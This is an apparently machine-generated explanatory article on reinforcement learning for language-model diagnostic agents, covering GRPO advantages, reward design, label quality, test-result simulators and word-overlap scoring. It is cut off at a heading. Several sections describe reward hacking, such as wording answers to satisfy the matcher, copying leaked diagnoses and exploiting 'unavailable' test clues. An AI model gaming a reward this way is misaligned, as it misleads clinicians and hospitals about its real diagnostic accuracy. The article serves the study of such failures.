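# Reinforcement learning for language-model diagnostic agents: designing the reward and testing whether it tracks correct diagnosis

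## How a language model is trained by reinforcement learning to diagnose

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. It may warn that two drugs interact, or list the diseases that would explain a set of symptoms. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write such a list from a case description in one step. A diagnostic agent first asks questions, searches medical records and literature, or orders tests, choosing each step based on the result of the last one, until it makes a diagnosis.

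Research groups now train language-model diagnostic agents by reinforcement learning. The agent works through a case, a program scores the result by comparing it with a recorded diagnosis, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This comparison is convenient because hospitals and medical journals hold many recorded diagnoses. It is also the source of most problems with the method, since the score can rise without the agent getting better at diagnosing patients.

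The steps an agent can take differ between systems. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, built Deep-DxSearch, an agent that mainly retrieves information. It can reason, look up a disease in a collection of guideline-derived profiles, match the patient against more than 150,000 earlier patient records, search the biomedical literature, or give a diagnosis. They intend it as an assistant whose sources a physician can check. Other agents order tests, and these are easier to use as an example.

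### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

A patient comes in with abdominal pain that has moved to the lower right side, along with nausea, diarrhoea and loss of appetite. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, describe how their agent, DiagAgent, handled this case. It put appendicitis at the top of its differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings, and ordered a complete blood count. The count showed too many neutrophils, white blood cells that multiply during infection and inflammation. The agent then ordered a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. The scan report described a dilated, fluid-filled appendix with signs of inflammation in the fat around it, and the agent ended the run with acute appendicitis. (No patient waited on these choices: a second language model, trained on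 hospital records, wrote the test results.)

A case that would be easy to diagnose with the blood count and scan provided becomes a different task when the model has to ask for them. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this active diagnosis, as opposed to static diagnosis, where the model gets the whole file at once. The paper examined 222 cases worked by MedGemma, a medical model from Google, 155 of which ended in error. The model ordered tests with no clear link to its own hypotheses, kept an early diagnosis despite contrary evidence, or switched between unrelated diagnoses. In long runs, it also lost track of which results it already had.

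Researchers usually formalize the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the situation. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the agent's choice.

| Element | Meaning | In the appendicitis case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Everything about the case that matters, seen or unseen | The complaint, the results of tests not yet ordered, the inflamed appendix |
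| Observation | The part that reaches the agent | The complaint, then the blood count, then the scan report |
| Action | One choice by the agent | Order a blood count, order a CT scan, diagnose |
| End of the run | The event after which no more actions follow | The diagnosis of acute appendicitis |
| Trajectory | The complete run, from first observation to last action | All of the above, in order |

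In *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can choose among 21 physical examinations, 42 diagnostic tests and eight specialist departments, and a typical case takes 20 to 30 decisions. A run ends when the agent diagnoses, when it abstains and hands the case to a human, or when it reaches a limit on the interaction. Throughout the run, the environment withholds the reference diagnosis, meaning the recorded diagnosis that counts as the right answer, because the agent could otherwise copy it. *PACT* (2026) likewise keeps the full record, the examination results and the target diagnosis in a hidden state, and its agent, which mostly talks, sees only the dialogue.

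Training changes the policy, the agent's learned way of choosing its next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) divides the policy into three parts: which information the agent requests, when it stops requesting, and what it does afterwards. An agent that stops too early commits to a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence, an error doctors call premature closure. If a lucky early guess earns the same score as a careful work-up, the score gives the agent no incentive to avoid this error.

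### Imitation first

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example trajectories and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to each next word in the examples. Hsu and colleagues had stronger models work through 2,896 published case reports, filtered the results, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 32,681 samples. This imitation alone raised the model's diagnostic accuracy from 51% to 74% on MedR-Bench, a public set of test cases, and from 46% to 69% on 300 harder rare-disease cases.

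SFT has a built-in limit, though, because it trains the model to imitate examples whether or not they show a good way to work. A medical record also shows only the tests that somebody ordered, so the model gets no information about what would have happened after a different choice. Qiu and colleagues tested whether more imitation would help by extending SFT of a 7-billion-parameter model to ten passes over the data. Accuracy stopped improving after about the third pass.

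In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from scores instead of examples. It produces its own trajectories, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This requires far more scores than doctors could supply by hand, so the scoring has to be automatic.

### From mathematics to medicine

Mathematics was a natural starting point because a program can compare a final number with the right one. Medical answers are harder to check because the same disease goes by several names, and exam questions tend to be multiple choice, which lets a model guess. In December 2024, Chen, Cai and colleagues addressed both problems in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions, dropped those that were too easy or had no single right answer, and rewrote the rest as 40,000 open questions, each with a short reference answer.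 They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to check whether a proposed answer meant the same as the reference. A correct answer received a reward of 1, an incorrect one 0.1, and a response that skipped the required reasoning 0.

Half of the questions were used for SFT and the other half for reinforcement learning, which came second. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's average over a set of medical benchmarks from 59.8 to 63.9, and the larger model's from 71.0 to 73.4. These gains are modest, and the questions still supplied all the facts up front, so the models didn't have to order tests such as a blood count.

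*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared a month later. DeepSeek trained a base model, without SFT, on problems whose answers a rule could check. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned scoring models for the reasoning tasks because it had found that large-scale training exploits their flaws. Rule-based checking is harder to use in medicine, since deciding whether two disease names mean the same thing usually takes some judgement.

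Chen and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeek-R1 later used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not need that network. Qiu and colleagues then applied GRPO to whole diagnostic runs, in which the model orders tests and reads the results.

### GRPO, step by step

GRPO compares several attempts at the same case. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the appendicitis case. It diagnoses appendicitis in one, which scores 1, and gastroenteritis in the other three, which score 0.

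1. The mean score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25.
2. The scores differ from the mean by +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The squares of these differences average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.43.
3. Each trajectory gets an *advantage*: its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The successful one gets 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73. The failures get −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58 each.
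4. The update changes the model's weights so that the words and actions of the +1.73 trajectory become more likely and those of the −0.58 trajectories less likely.

Two mechanisms keep step 4 from changing the policy too much. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value when the agent made the attempts. A penalty term keeps the policy close to a reference policy, often the model after SFT.

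(Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four. The standard deviation is then 0.5 and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. The pattern is the same.)

| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
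| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to penalise |

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the case. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) A rare success gets a large positive advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

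One reason to train by imitation first is that every trajectory sampled for a case may miss the diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model diagnosed 16.9% of test cases correctly before any training and 36.1% after a short round of SFT on 1,000 hand-picked cases. They sampled five trajectories per case. If every case were equally hard, all five would miss the diagnosis about 40% of the time before SFT and about 11% after it. Both figures are too low because real cases vary in difficulty, but SFT clearly makes such complete misses less common.

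Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores, which matters a great deal for reward design. If the scores are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 instead of 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation both shrink tenfold, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. Because GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, a wrong answer that earns a small score is reinforced as strongly as a correct one whenever the other attempts earn nothing. Under the HuatuoGPT-o1 scoring rule, this would happen in a group with one wrong answer and three badly formed ones, although Chen and colleagues used PPO and so did not face exactly this problem. The same arithmetic applies to partial credit, a reward between zero and full marks for an answer that is partly right.

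In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, a short SFT round followed by GRPO gave higher accuracy than imitation alone, meaning SFT on the full training set. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 61.5% versus 45.3%, a 14-billion-parameter model 62.7% versus 47.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family 53.3% versus 47.1%. The size of the gain clearly depends on the starting model. Some of the difference may be due to familiarity with the simulator, because the test ran in the same one where the GRPO agents had practised and the SFT models had never trained there.

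### Paying for the result or for the steps

The worked example uses an outcome reward, meaning that the score depends only on the final diagnosis. In the notation of *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the reward is zero at every step before the last, and the reward at the last step is the whole score. This signal is sparse because an agent that makes 25 decisions receives only one score, and standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to all 25. If the successful attempt at the appendicitis case also included a pointless thyroid test, that test would get an advantage of +1.73 too. This should average out over many cases, because pointless tests also appear in failed attempts, but that takes a lot of runs.

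A process reward gives credit for intermediate steps, such as a useful search or a well-chosen test. DiagAgent's full reward includes one that compares the tests the agent ordered with those in a reference work-up drawn from the patient's record. Adding it to the diagnosis reward raised accuracy from 58.3% to 62.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 60.4% to 61.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, though the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The improvement was much clearer in what the process reward directly targets, agreement with the reference tests. On a score that penalises both missing and surplus tests, agreement rose from 35 to 44 out of 100 for the larger model and from 33 to 44 for the smaller. Zheng and colleagues report a larger effect on diagnosis. In their study, rewarding the search as well as the answer improved accuracy by 13.7% over rewarding the answer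 alone.

A process reward requires someone to define a good step. A step could count as good if it matches a test in the record, but that definition is poor wherever the original doctors ordered too many tests or missed something. Zhan and colleagues take a middle course. They give no separate reward for gathering evidence, but they compare decisions made at similar stages of different runs, so two actions in the same run can receive different credit.

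### Three things that look like one

Any of these rewards rests on a chain of stand-ins. It helps to keep three things apart:

- **The patient's true condition**, which nobody may ever know for certain.
- **The reference diagnosis**, which is what the record says.
- **The matcher's score**, which is the number that a procedure (a rule, a word comparison, another language model) produces when it compares the agent's answer with the reference diagnosis.

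Suppose the patient with abdominal pain has Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation that can look like appendicitis, but the hospital recorded appendicitis at discharge. The model diagnoses Crohn's disease in three of four attempts and appendicitis in the other. Because the record is wrong, a correct calculation gives the appendicitis attempt a score of 1 and an advantage of +1.73, and gives each of the three Crohn's disease attempts an advantage of −0.58.

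A discharge note may list several conditions, but Qiu and colleagues had a language model build each training case around a single primary one. An agent that correctly names another of the patient's diseases therefore gets no credit for it.

The matcher also makes errors, and each one gives the model the wrong reward. Chen and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found 96.5% of them correct for answers from the first training stage and 94.5% for answers from the second. A simple search for the reference answer in the response was correct only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time, so a model trained with it would get the wrong reward for more than a quarter of its answers.

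A little bookkeeping separates the errors. Let M be the average matcher's score, D the share of answers that really name the reference disease, and T the share that name the patient's true condition. Then

M − T = (M − D) + (D − T)

where the first bracket is the matcher's error and the second is the record's. Suppose training lifts M from 0.40 to 0.60, D from 0.38 to 0.48 and T from 0.36 to 0.44. The training log shows a gain of 20 points. Ten of them come from answers that the matcher should have rejected, two from agreeing with mistaken records, and eight from better diagnosis. Only M appears in the log.

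Even T does not measure whether the agent gathered enough evidence or responded to an emergency. In Zhan and colleagues' evaluation, the agent diagnosed 37.1% of cases correctly, but only 32.5% if it also had to obtain at least half of the available test evidence. About one in eight correct diagnoses was therefore made with less than half of that evidence. DiagAgent correctly identified a ruptured ectopic pregnancy in an unstable patient but left out emergency resuscitation and a call to the surgeons, the two items that the reviewing physicians had weighted most heavily. Its developers fairly answer that treatment was outside its scope, but a reward for diagnosis alone would still have given the agent full credit.

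### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. Here, the matcher's score is a proxy for correct and safe diagnosis. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The gaps just described make this possible. An agent can learn to word its answers so that the matcher accepts them, to reproduce habits found in the records, or to name the right diagnosis after steps no doctor would defend.

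In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, when every possible policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and therefore useless. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the policy that training produces is good.

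In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking more practically. They start from a base policy, which is the policy before optimisation. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. One of their test environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward tracks the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. The two correlate under ordinary treatment, but optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from about −73,000 to about −599,000.

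For diagnosis, the natural base policy is the model after SFT. The bookkeeping example above is not hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, because T went up. But more than half of the apparent gain was false, and a hospital that bought the agent based on M would have been misled. The broader definition is therefore more useful here.

Their account also explains why a matcher can pass every check before training and fail afterwards. The checks cover the kinds of answer that the SFT model gives. Reinforcement learning then moves the agent towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that the SFT model almost never gave and nobody examined. The verdicts that Chen and colleagues checked by hand were two points less accurate in the second stage than in the first. This is consistent with their account, but on 200 answers a drop that small could easily be chance.

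## Preparing the cases, the reference diagnoses and the simulated patient

A training case for a diagnostic agent needs an opening description of the patient, a reference diagnosis to score against, and a way to return results when the agent orders a test. Hospitals and journals have plenty of material for the first two, but it was written for other purposes, so developers have to turn it into cases. Test results are harder to supply because the agent may order tests that the patient never had.

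### Where the reference diagnoses come from

Zheng and colleagues assembled 24,142 cases for Deep-DxSearch from seven collections, and what counts as the correct diagnosis differs in nearly every one.

| Collection | Cases | Who settled the diagnosis | Weakness as a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, discharge summaries from one Boston hospital | 9,441 | The treating team, at the end of the stay | One hospital's habits; later findings may be missing |
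| PMC-Patients, case reports from medical journals | 6,421 | The authors of the report | Unusual patients |
| MedDialog, online consultations | 3,206 | A doctor reading messages, normally without an examination | Often provisional |
| RareArena and RareBench, rare-disease collections | 3,519 | The clinicians and curators behind each collection | Rare diseases turn up far more often than in a clinic |
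| Xinhua Hospital, rare diseases (testing only) | 798 | The hospital's doctors | One hospital's habits |
| Mendeley, a table linking diseases to symptoms (testing only) | 757 | The compilers of the table | Closer to a textbook than to a patient |

For MIMIC-IV cases, Qiu and colleagues take the diagnosis from the text under the heading "discharge diagnosis". That is what the treating team had concluded by the time the patient left, and a biopsy result that arrived a week later may never have changed it. Zheng and colleagues also use the hospital's ICD codes to separate common diseases from rare ones. (ICD is the International Classification of Diseases. American hospitals bill by these codes, so payment rules can influence which one a coder picks.)

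Published case reports tend to have more reliable reference diagnoses, because their authors could wait for every result and reviewers could object. But journals favor unusual cases. Hsu and colleagues, who built their training environments entirely from case reports, warn that these reports mostly document unusual or diagnosis-relevant findings. An agent trained only on case reports would mostly see patients for whom the common explanation is wrong.

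Pathology probably offers the strongest label for an individual patient, because the diagnosis is based on the tissue itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 959 such cases from a Chinese teaching platform and the *Chinese Journal of Pathology*. By contrast, DDXPlus, one of Qiu and colleagues' test sets, consists of computer-generated patients, so there is no real patient whose diagnosis a label could get wrong.

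None of these four projects compared its reference diagnoses with later evidence, such as an autopsy or a year of follow-up, so the share that are wrong about the patient is unknown. The developers did make narrower checks, which are clearest in the Deep-DxSearch data.

### From raw record to training case

Most of Zheng and colleagues' raw documents went through five steps. (Mendeley and RareBench were already structured.)

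1. They sorted cases into common and rare. A disease counted as rare if Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases, listed it, or if BioLORD, a model that turns medical terms into vectors, placed it very close to an Orphanet entry.
2. GPT-4o discarded records with garbled text or too little history, and records in which the diagnosis contradicted the patient's presentation or came before it.
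3. GPT-4o extracted the confirmed diagnosis and the symptoms, keeping current symptoms apart from past illnesses. A second pass compared each extracted item with the source text.
4. A case qualified for training or testing only if the disease was a well-defined entity and the symptoms did not simply restate it. Usable records that fell short went into the database of earlier patients that the agent can search.
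5. BioLORD matched each symptom to the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormal findings, and each disease to an ICD or Orphanet code.

The remaining cases are much tidier than those seen in a clinic. Some patients go home with "abdominal pain, cause unknown", and the requirement for a well-defined disease removes these cases, so the agent is never given one where the correct answer is that no cause was found. The filter for contradictions is even riskier. A diagnosis that seems to contradict the presentation may be a clerical mistake, but it may also belong to an atypical patient, and which cases stay depends on what GPT-4o treats as typical.

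The losses can be large. When Qiu and colleagues prepared test cases from 3,000 recent case reports by a comparable route, 631 survived.

Step 4 also guards against leakage, where the diagnosis appears in what the agent sees at the start. Leaks in a discharge summary can be easy to miss. For example, the history may mention a transfer "for treatment of appendicitis" or list a drug used for only one disease. Qiu and colleagues removed cases whose discharge diagnosis already appeared in the medical history. They then filtered again because the language model that wrote the opening descriptions sometimes included the diagnosis.

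Under GRPO, a leaked case harms training when only some attempts in a group copy the answer. If two of four attempts copy the leaked diagnosis and score 1, while the other two work through the tests and get the diagnosis wrong, the copying attempts get an advantage of +1.00 and the other two get −1.00. If all four copy the answer, their scores are equal and their advantages are zero, so the case does no harm.

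### What the physicians' audit found

Three senior physicians reviewed a random sample of 150 prepared cases from Deep-DxSearch.

| Collection | Correct disease label | No leaked answer | Correct disease code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, common diseases | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| PMC-Patients | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| MIMIC-IV, rare diseases | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 29 of 36 |
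| RareArena | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Xinhua Hospital | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Total | 148 of 150 (98.7%) | 145 of 150 (96.7%) | 139 of 161 (86.3%) |

The totals slightly overstate the quality of the training data, because a third of the sample came from Xinhua Hospital, whose cases were used only for testing and had no label errors or leaks. In the collections used for training, 98 of 100 labels were correct and 95 of 100 cases were free of leakage. The rare MIMIC-IV cases had the most leaks, 3 in 25, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The physicians sampled no MedDialog cases, although these online consultations make up 13% of the whole set and seem likely to contain vague diagnoses.

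Zheng and colleagues also count 143 of the 150 cases as free of extraction errors. Some of those cases must still be missing symptoms, because in the RareArena sample the pipeline missed 20 of 210 symptoms, yet they count only one case as faulty.

About one in seven disease codes was wrong. A reward that compares codes instead of names would score a correct answer as an error whenever the reference code is wrong.

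A larger limitation is that the audit only checked whether the prepared case agreed with the source document, so it would miss a wrong diagnosis in the source that GPT-4o had copied accurately.

### Debatable labels

A second exercise by the same group bore more directly on whether the reference diagnoses were correct. Three outside physicians examined 216 cases, half involving common diseases and half rare ones, in which the reference diagnosis was missing from the agent's top five. They assigned each failure to one or more of twelve causes. The counts below are averages over the three physicians.

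| Cause | Common diseases (108 failures) | Rare diseases (108 failures) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debatable reference diagnosis | 40 | 15.3 |
| Premature closure | 24 | 31 |
| Failure to identify key features | 20 | 15 |
| Failed differential diagnosis | 12 | 18.7 |

In 37% of the common-disease failures, the physicians thought the reference diagnosis was open to dispute. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the agent's answer was often clinically justifiable. This is compatible with the 98.7% from the audit, since a label can match the patient's record even when another diagnosis is also reasonable.

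The 37% covers only cases where the agent and the label disagreed, so it is not an error rate for the whole data set. Suppose the labelled diagnosis was missing from the agent's top five in 40% of common-disease cases. Debatable labels among those misses would then affect about 15% of all common-disease cases, and there would be more among the cases where the agent happened to agree with a debatable label. However, a debatable label is not necessarily wrong, and a physician who has just read a model's fluent reasoning may be inclined to judge it generously.

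What do such labels do to a reward? Take a breathless elderly patient for whom doctors could defend either heart failure or pneumonia, and suppose that the hospital recorded heart failure in 60% of such cases. If the agent answers "heart failure" with probability *q*, its expected reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The expected reward rises until *q* = 1. An agent whose answers matched the real uncertainty (*q* = 0.6) would earn 0.52, and one that always answered "heart failure" would earn 0.60. Training therefore pushes the agent towards a certainty that the doctors didn't have, and towards whichever diagnosis was favoured by the hospital that supplied the records.

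Random clerical errors in the reference diagnoses do much less harm than systematic disagreements, and can matter less even when there are more of them. If a tenth of the labels are swapped at random, the correct diagnosis still receives an average reward of 0.9, and no other answer averages more than 0.1. The agent needs more cases, but it still learns to give the correct diagnosis.

### Answering an order for a test that nobody ran

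The MIMIC-IV patients in Qiu and colleagues' training data had an average of 29 tests on record, but an agent that explores will soon order one that isn't there. For example, a patient with appendicitis may have had a CT scan but no ultrasound, and the environment has to return something when the agent orders the ultrasound.

#### DiagGym: generate the result

Qiu and colleagues' simulator, DiagGym, generates every test result, including results for tests that the patient really had. It is a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 114,239 MIMIC-IV records. It takes the patient's profile, the results so far and the name of the requested test, and returns a result in plain text in about half a second on one graphics processor. The profile includes the final diagnosis, which the agent cannot see.

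DiagGym was tested on 863 patients, each with a different disease. GPT-4o judged 96.9% of its complete work-ups to be consistent, meaning free of contradictions and in keeping with the patient's profile. The figure was 92.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, the closest rival, and 88.8% for DeepSeek-v3, a general model nearly a hundred times larger than DiagGym. Three physicians then rated 100 cases. By majority vote, 95% of DiagGym's work-ups were coherent, compared with 54% of DeepSeek-v3's. GPT-4o seems to have been far too lenient with DeepSeek-v3, so the physicians' figures are more useful.

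Consistency is fairly easy to achieve for a model that has the diagnosis in its input. Resemblance to the patient's actual results is harder, and GPT-4o scored DiagGym 3.57 out of 5 on it, compared with 2.58 for DeepSeek-v3. The physicians scored both higher, at 4.49 and 4.09 respectively.

Real tests can also be misleading, as when a scan looks normal early in appendicitis. DiagGym learned from real results, so it should reproduce some of this, and the spread of its numerical results is close to that of real ones (a normalised variance of 4.65, against 5.31 for real results). But none of these measures shows how often a simulated test misses a disease, which determines how much an agent should trust a negative result.

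Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain complaint have appendicitis, and that a scan gives a false positive in 10% of those who don't. Suppose also that the scan detects 80% of appendicitis cases in reality but 95% in the simulator, because the simulator is biased towards results that fit the diagnosis.

- In reality, the chance of appendicitis after a negative scan is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9%.
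- In the simulator, it is (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 2%.

An agent that practised in this simulator would learn to drop appendicitis too readily.

DiagGym generates test results from the recorded diagnosis, even when that diagnosis is wrong. For the Crohn's patient whom the hospital recorded as having appendicitis, it will tend to produce a scan with an inflamed appendix. The opening history, with perhaps months of diarrhoea, still comes from the real patient. The agent therefore sees a Crohn's history followed by results that confirm appendicitis, and nothing inside the environment could reveal the mistake.

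Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DiagGym is a statistical model of text and not a verified model of disease, and that MIMIC-IV may bias it towards emergency and intensive care.

#### RAGES: reuse, look up, then guess

Hua and colleagues invent less. Their simulator, RAGES, works on pathology tests, mostly stains that show whether a tissue sample contains a particular protein. It fills in the requested results in order of reliability:

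1. If the case report contains the result, RAGES reuses it, with a confidence of 1.
2. Otherwise it consults a knowledge base of more than 24,000 links between 1,629 diseases and 465 protein markers, with a confidence of 0.8.
3. If that fails too, DeepSeek-R1 guesses from the true diagnosis, with a confidence of 0.6.

RAGES also drops some low-confidence results at random, to imitate tests that fail in the laboratory.

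Hua and colleagues report that 84.8% of the generated results were correct when the model had both the recorded results and the knowledge base, a small gain over the 80.2% it reached with neither and the roughly 82% it reached with either one alone. They had a language model judge whether each result was reasonable given the true diagnosis, so the 84.8% appears to measure plausibility rather than agreement with the patient's own slides. Only 287 of the 959 training cases came with real test results to compare against.

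A textbook association can be false for a particular patient, since a tumour may lack a marker that most tumours of its type carry. An agent that always received the typical pattern would never practise on the exceptions. The guesses are riskier still. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, a man with a history of liver cancer has a mass in the floor of his mouth. The agent orders a long list of markers, including "ACCP", an abbreviation that normally refers to a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis. The result is positive, and the agent cites it as evidence for liver cancer. Because the final diagnosis is right, an outcome reward would reinforce the whole run, including the use of ACCP as evidence.

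Hua and colleagues used RAGES offline, which limited the damage in this study. The agent could not repeatedly order tests from it during reinforcement learning and discover which orders produced helpful answers. They suggest connecting RAGES to the training loop in future, which would remove that protection.

#### MedAction: answer "unavailable"

Hsu and colleagues' environment returns only test results documented in the case report, and otherwise answers that the test is unavailable. Since the agent may word an order in many ways, the reinforcement-learning version first looks for an exact match, then for known synonyms, and finally uses a language model to judge whether the order and a documented test are the same.

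There is a good argument for letting some test orders fail. Hsu and colleagues also trained a model to imitate idealised runs, in which every test returned an informative result, but it diagnosed no more accurately than the original model prompted to reason in a structured way. The trained model had learned the format but got stuck as soon as a test was missing.

A test missing from a case report is an unintended clue to the diagnosis, because doctors order tests for the diseases they suspect and authors report the ones that mattered. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and the key test for the first appears in 90% of reports about that disease but only 30% of reports about the second. If the agent requests the test and is told it is "unavailable", the probability of the first disease falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. In a hospital, a test being unavailable because the scanner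 is broken isn't evidence about the patient's disease.

The prompts that Hsu and colleagues used to generate their imitation data make this worse. The environment attributes a test's unavailability to equipment maintenance or a lack of specialised staff, yet the agent is instructed to treat an unavailable test as a reason to change its diagnostic direction. An agent that followed this literally would give up a hypothesis because a machine was broken. The reinforcement-learning version omits these explanations and defines "unavailable" as meaning that the test was not part of this case's work-up, which is more honest but gives the agent the clue directly.

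Missing data affects routine tests most, because authors often leave them out of case reports. In the reinforcement-learning version, the agent can order one test per turn and has at most eight turns. If it orders a blood count that is missing from the report, it uses up a turn and gets no result, so it has an incentive to skip a test that an emergency department would normally run first.

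## Scoring a diagnosis by the words it shares with the reference

When a run ends, the matcher compares the agent's diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, both short pieces of text, and returns a number. The fastest method is to compare their words, which takes almost no computing time, always gives the same result for the same pair, and involves no second model with errors of its own. But it works badly for disease names, because one disease can have two names with no word in common, and diseases that need different treatment can have names that differ by a single character.

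### Exact matching

The simplest rule gives 1 if the agent's diagnosis is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Programs normalise the text first so that trivial differences don't count. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation, then gives a score of 1 if the answer equals any of the accepted reference answers.

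Suppose the reference is "acute appendicitis", and four attempts at the case end in "Acute appendicitis", "appendicitis", "appendicitis, acute" and "gastroenteritis". The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the first attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so it discourages two correct answers as strongly as the wrong one.

Results in *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) show how much wording can matter. The researchers scored models by exact match and by how close each answer was to the reference in the ICD-10 hierarchy of diseases. One baseline was a 7-billion-parameter search agent rewarded only for exact matches. The table compares it with GPT-5.2, which had no training on these labels.

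| Test set and score | GPT-5.2 | Agent trained on exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedDDx-Plus (source of the training cases), exact match | 20.0 | 55.4 |
| MedDDx-Plus, ICD-10 score | 42.9 | 58.8 |
| Urology consultations (new to the agent), exact match | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Urology consultations, ICD-10 score | 31.9 | 20.5 |

On MedDDx-Plus, the small agent's lead shrinks from 35 points to 16 once the score no longer demands identical wording. On the urology cases, the ranking reverses. Part of what the agent learned was evidently the house style of the labels. (The ICD-10 score also gives credit for related diseases, so the gap between the two scores is not purely a matter of synonyms.)

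Exact matching can also give every attempt at a hard case a score of zero, so the agent learns nothing from it. A 3-billion-parameter model without training or search tools matched the MedDDx-Plus label in only 0.3% of cases. At that rate, about 98% of groups of eight attempts would contain no match. Yet when Miao and colleagues trained this model as a search agent on exact match alone, it reached 54.3%. Retrieval probably produced the first few successes, and standard labels are easier to learn than the free wording of discharge summaries.

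Miao and colleagues object that exact matching gives no credit to "allergic sinusitis" when the reference is "allergic rhinitis", and they describe such answers as clinically correct. The example is debatable. Rhinitis affects the lining of the nose and sinusitis affects the sinuses, so a strict examiner might also give the answer zero.

### Partial credit for shared words

Token overlap gives such answers something in between. A token can be a word or a piece of a word, and the examples here use whole words. Let *G* be the set of words in the agent's answer, *T* the set of words in the reference, and *C* the words that appear in both. Then

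- recall = |*C*| / |*T*|, the share of the reference that the answer covers
- precision = |*C*| / |*G*|, the share of the answer that belongs to the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The last column below contains the cube root of recall, which Deep-DxSearch uses to score searches.

| Reference | Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cube root of recall |
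| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| type 2 diabetes mellitus | type 1 diabetes mellitus | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| acute myeloid leukemia | acute lymphoblastic leukemia | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| acute appendicitis | appendicitis | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Crohn's disease | Alzheimer's disease | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| myocardial infarction | heart attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

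Of these answers, a doctor would accept only "appendicitis" and "heart attack", yet the wrong type of diabetes has higher recall than either. "Appendicitis" scores no higher than a dementia proposed for a bowel disease, which gets a recall of one half because both names contain the word "disease". A correct answer with the British spelling "leukaemia" would lose a third of its recall.

These errors are systematic, so adding more cases won't average them out. Long diagnosis names make the problem worse because they tend to share many words with the names of related diagnoses and differ in the one word that matters.

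### Lists of guesses

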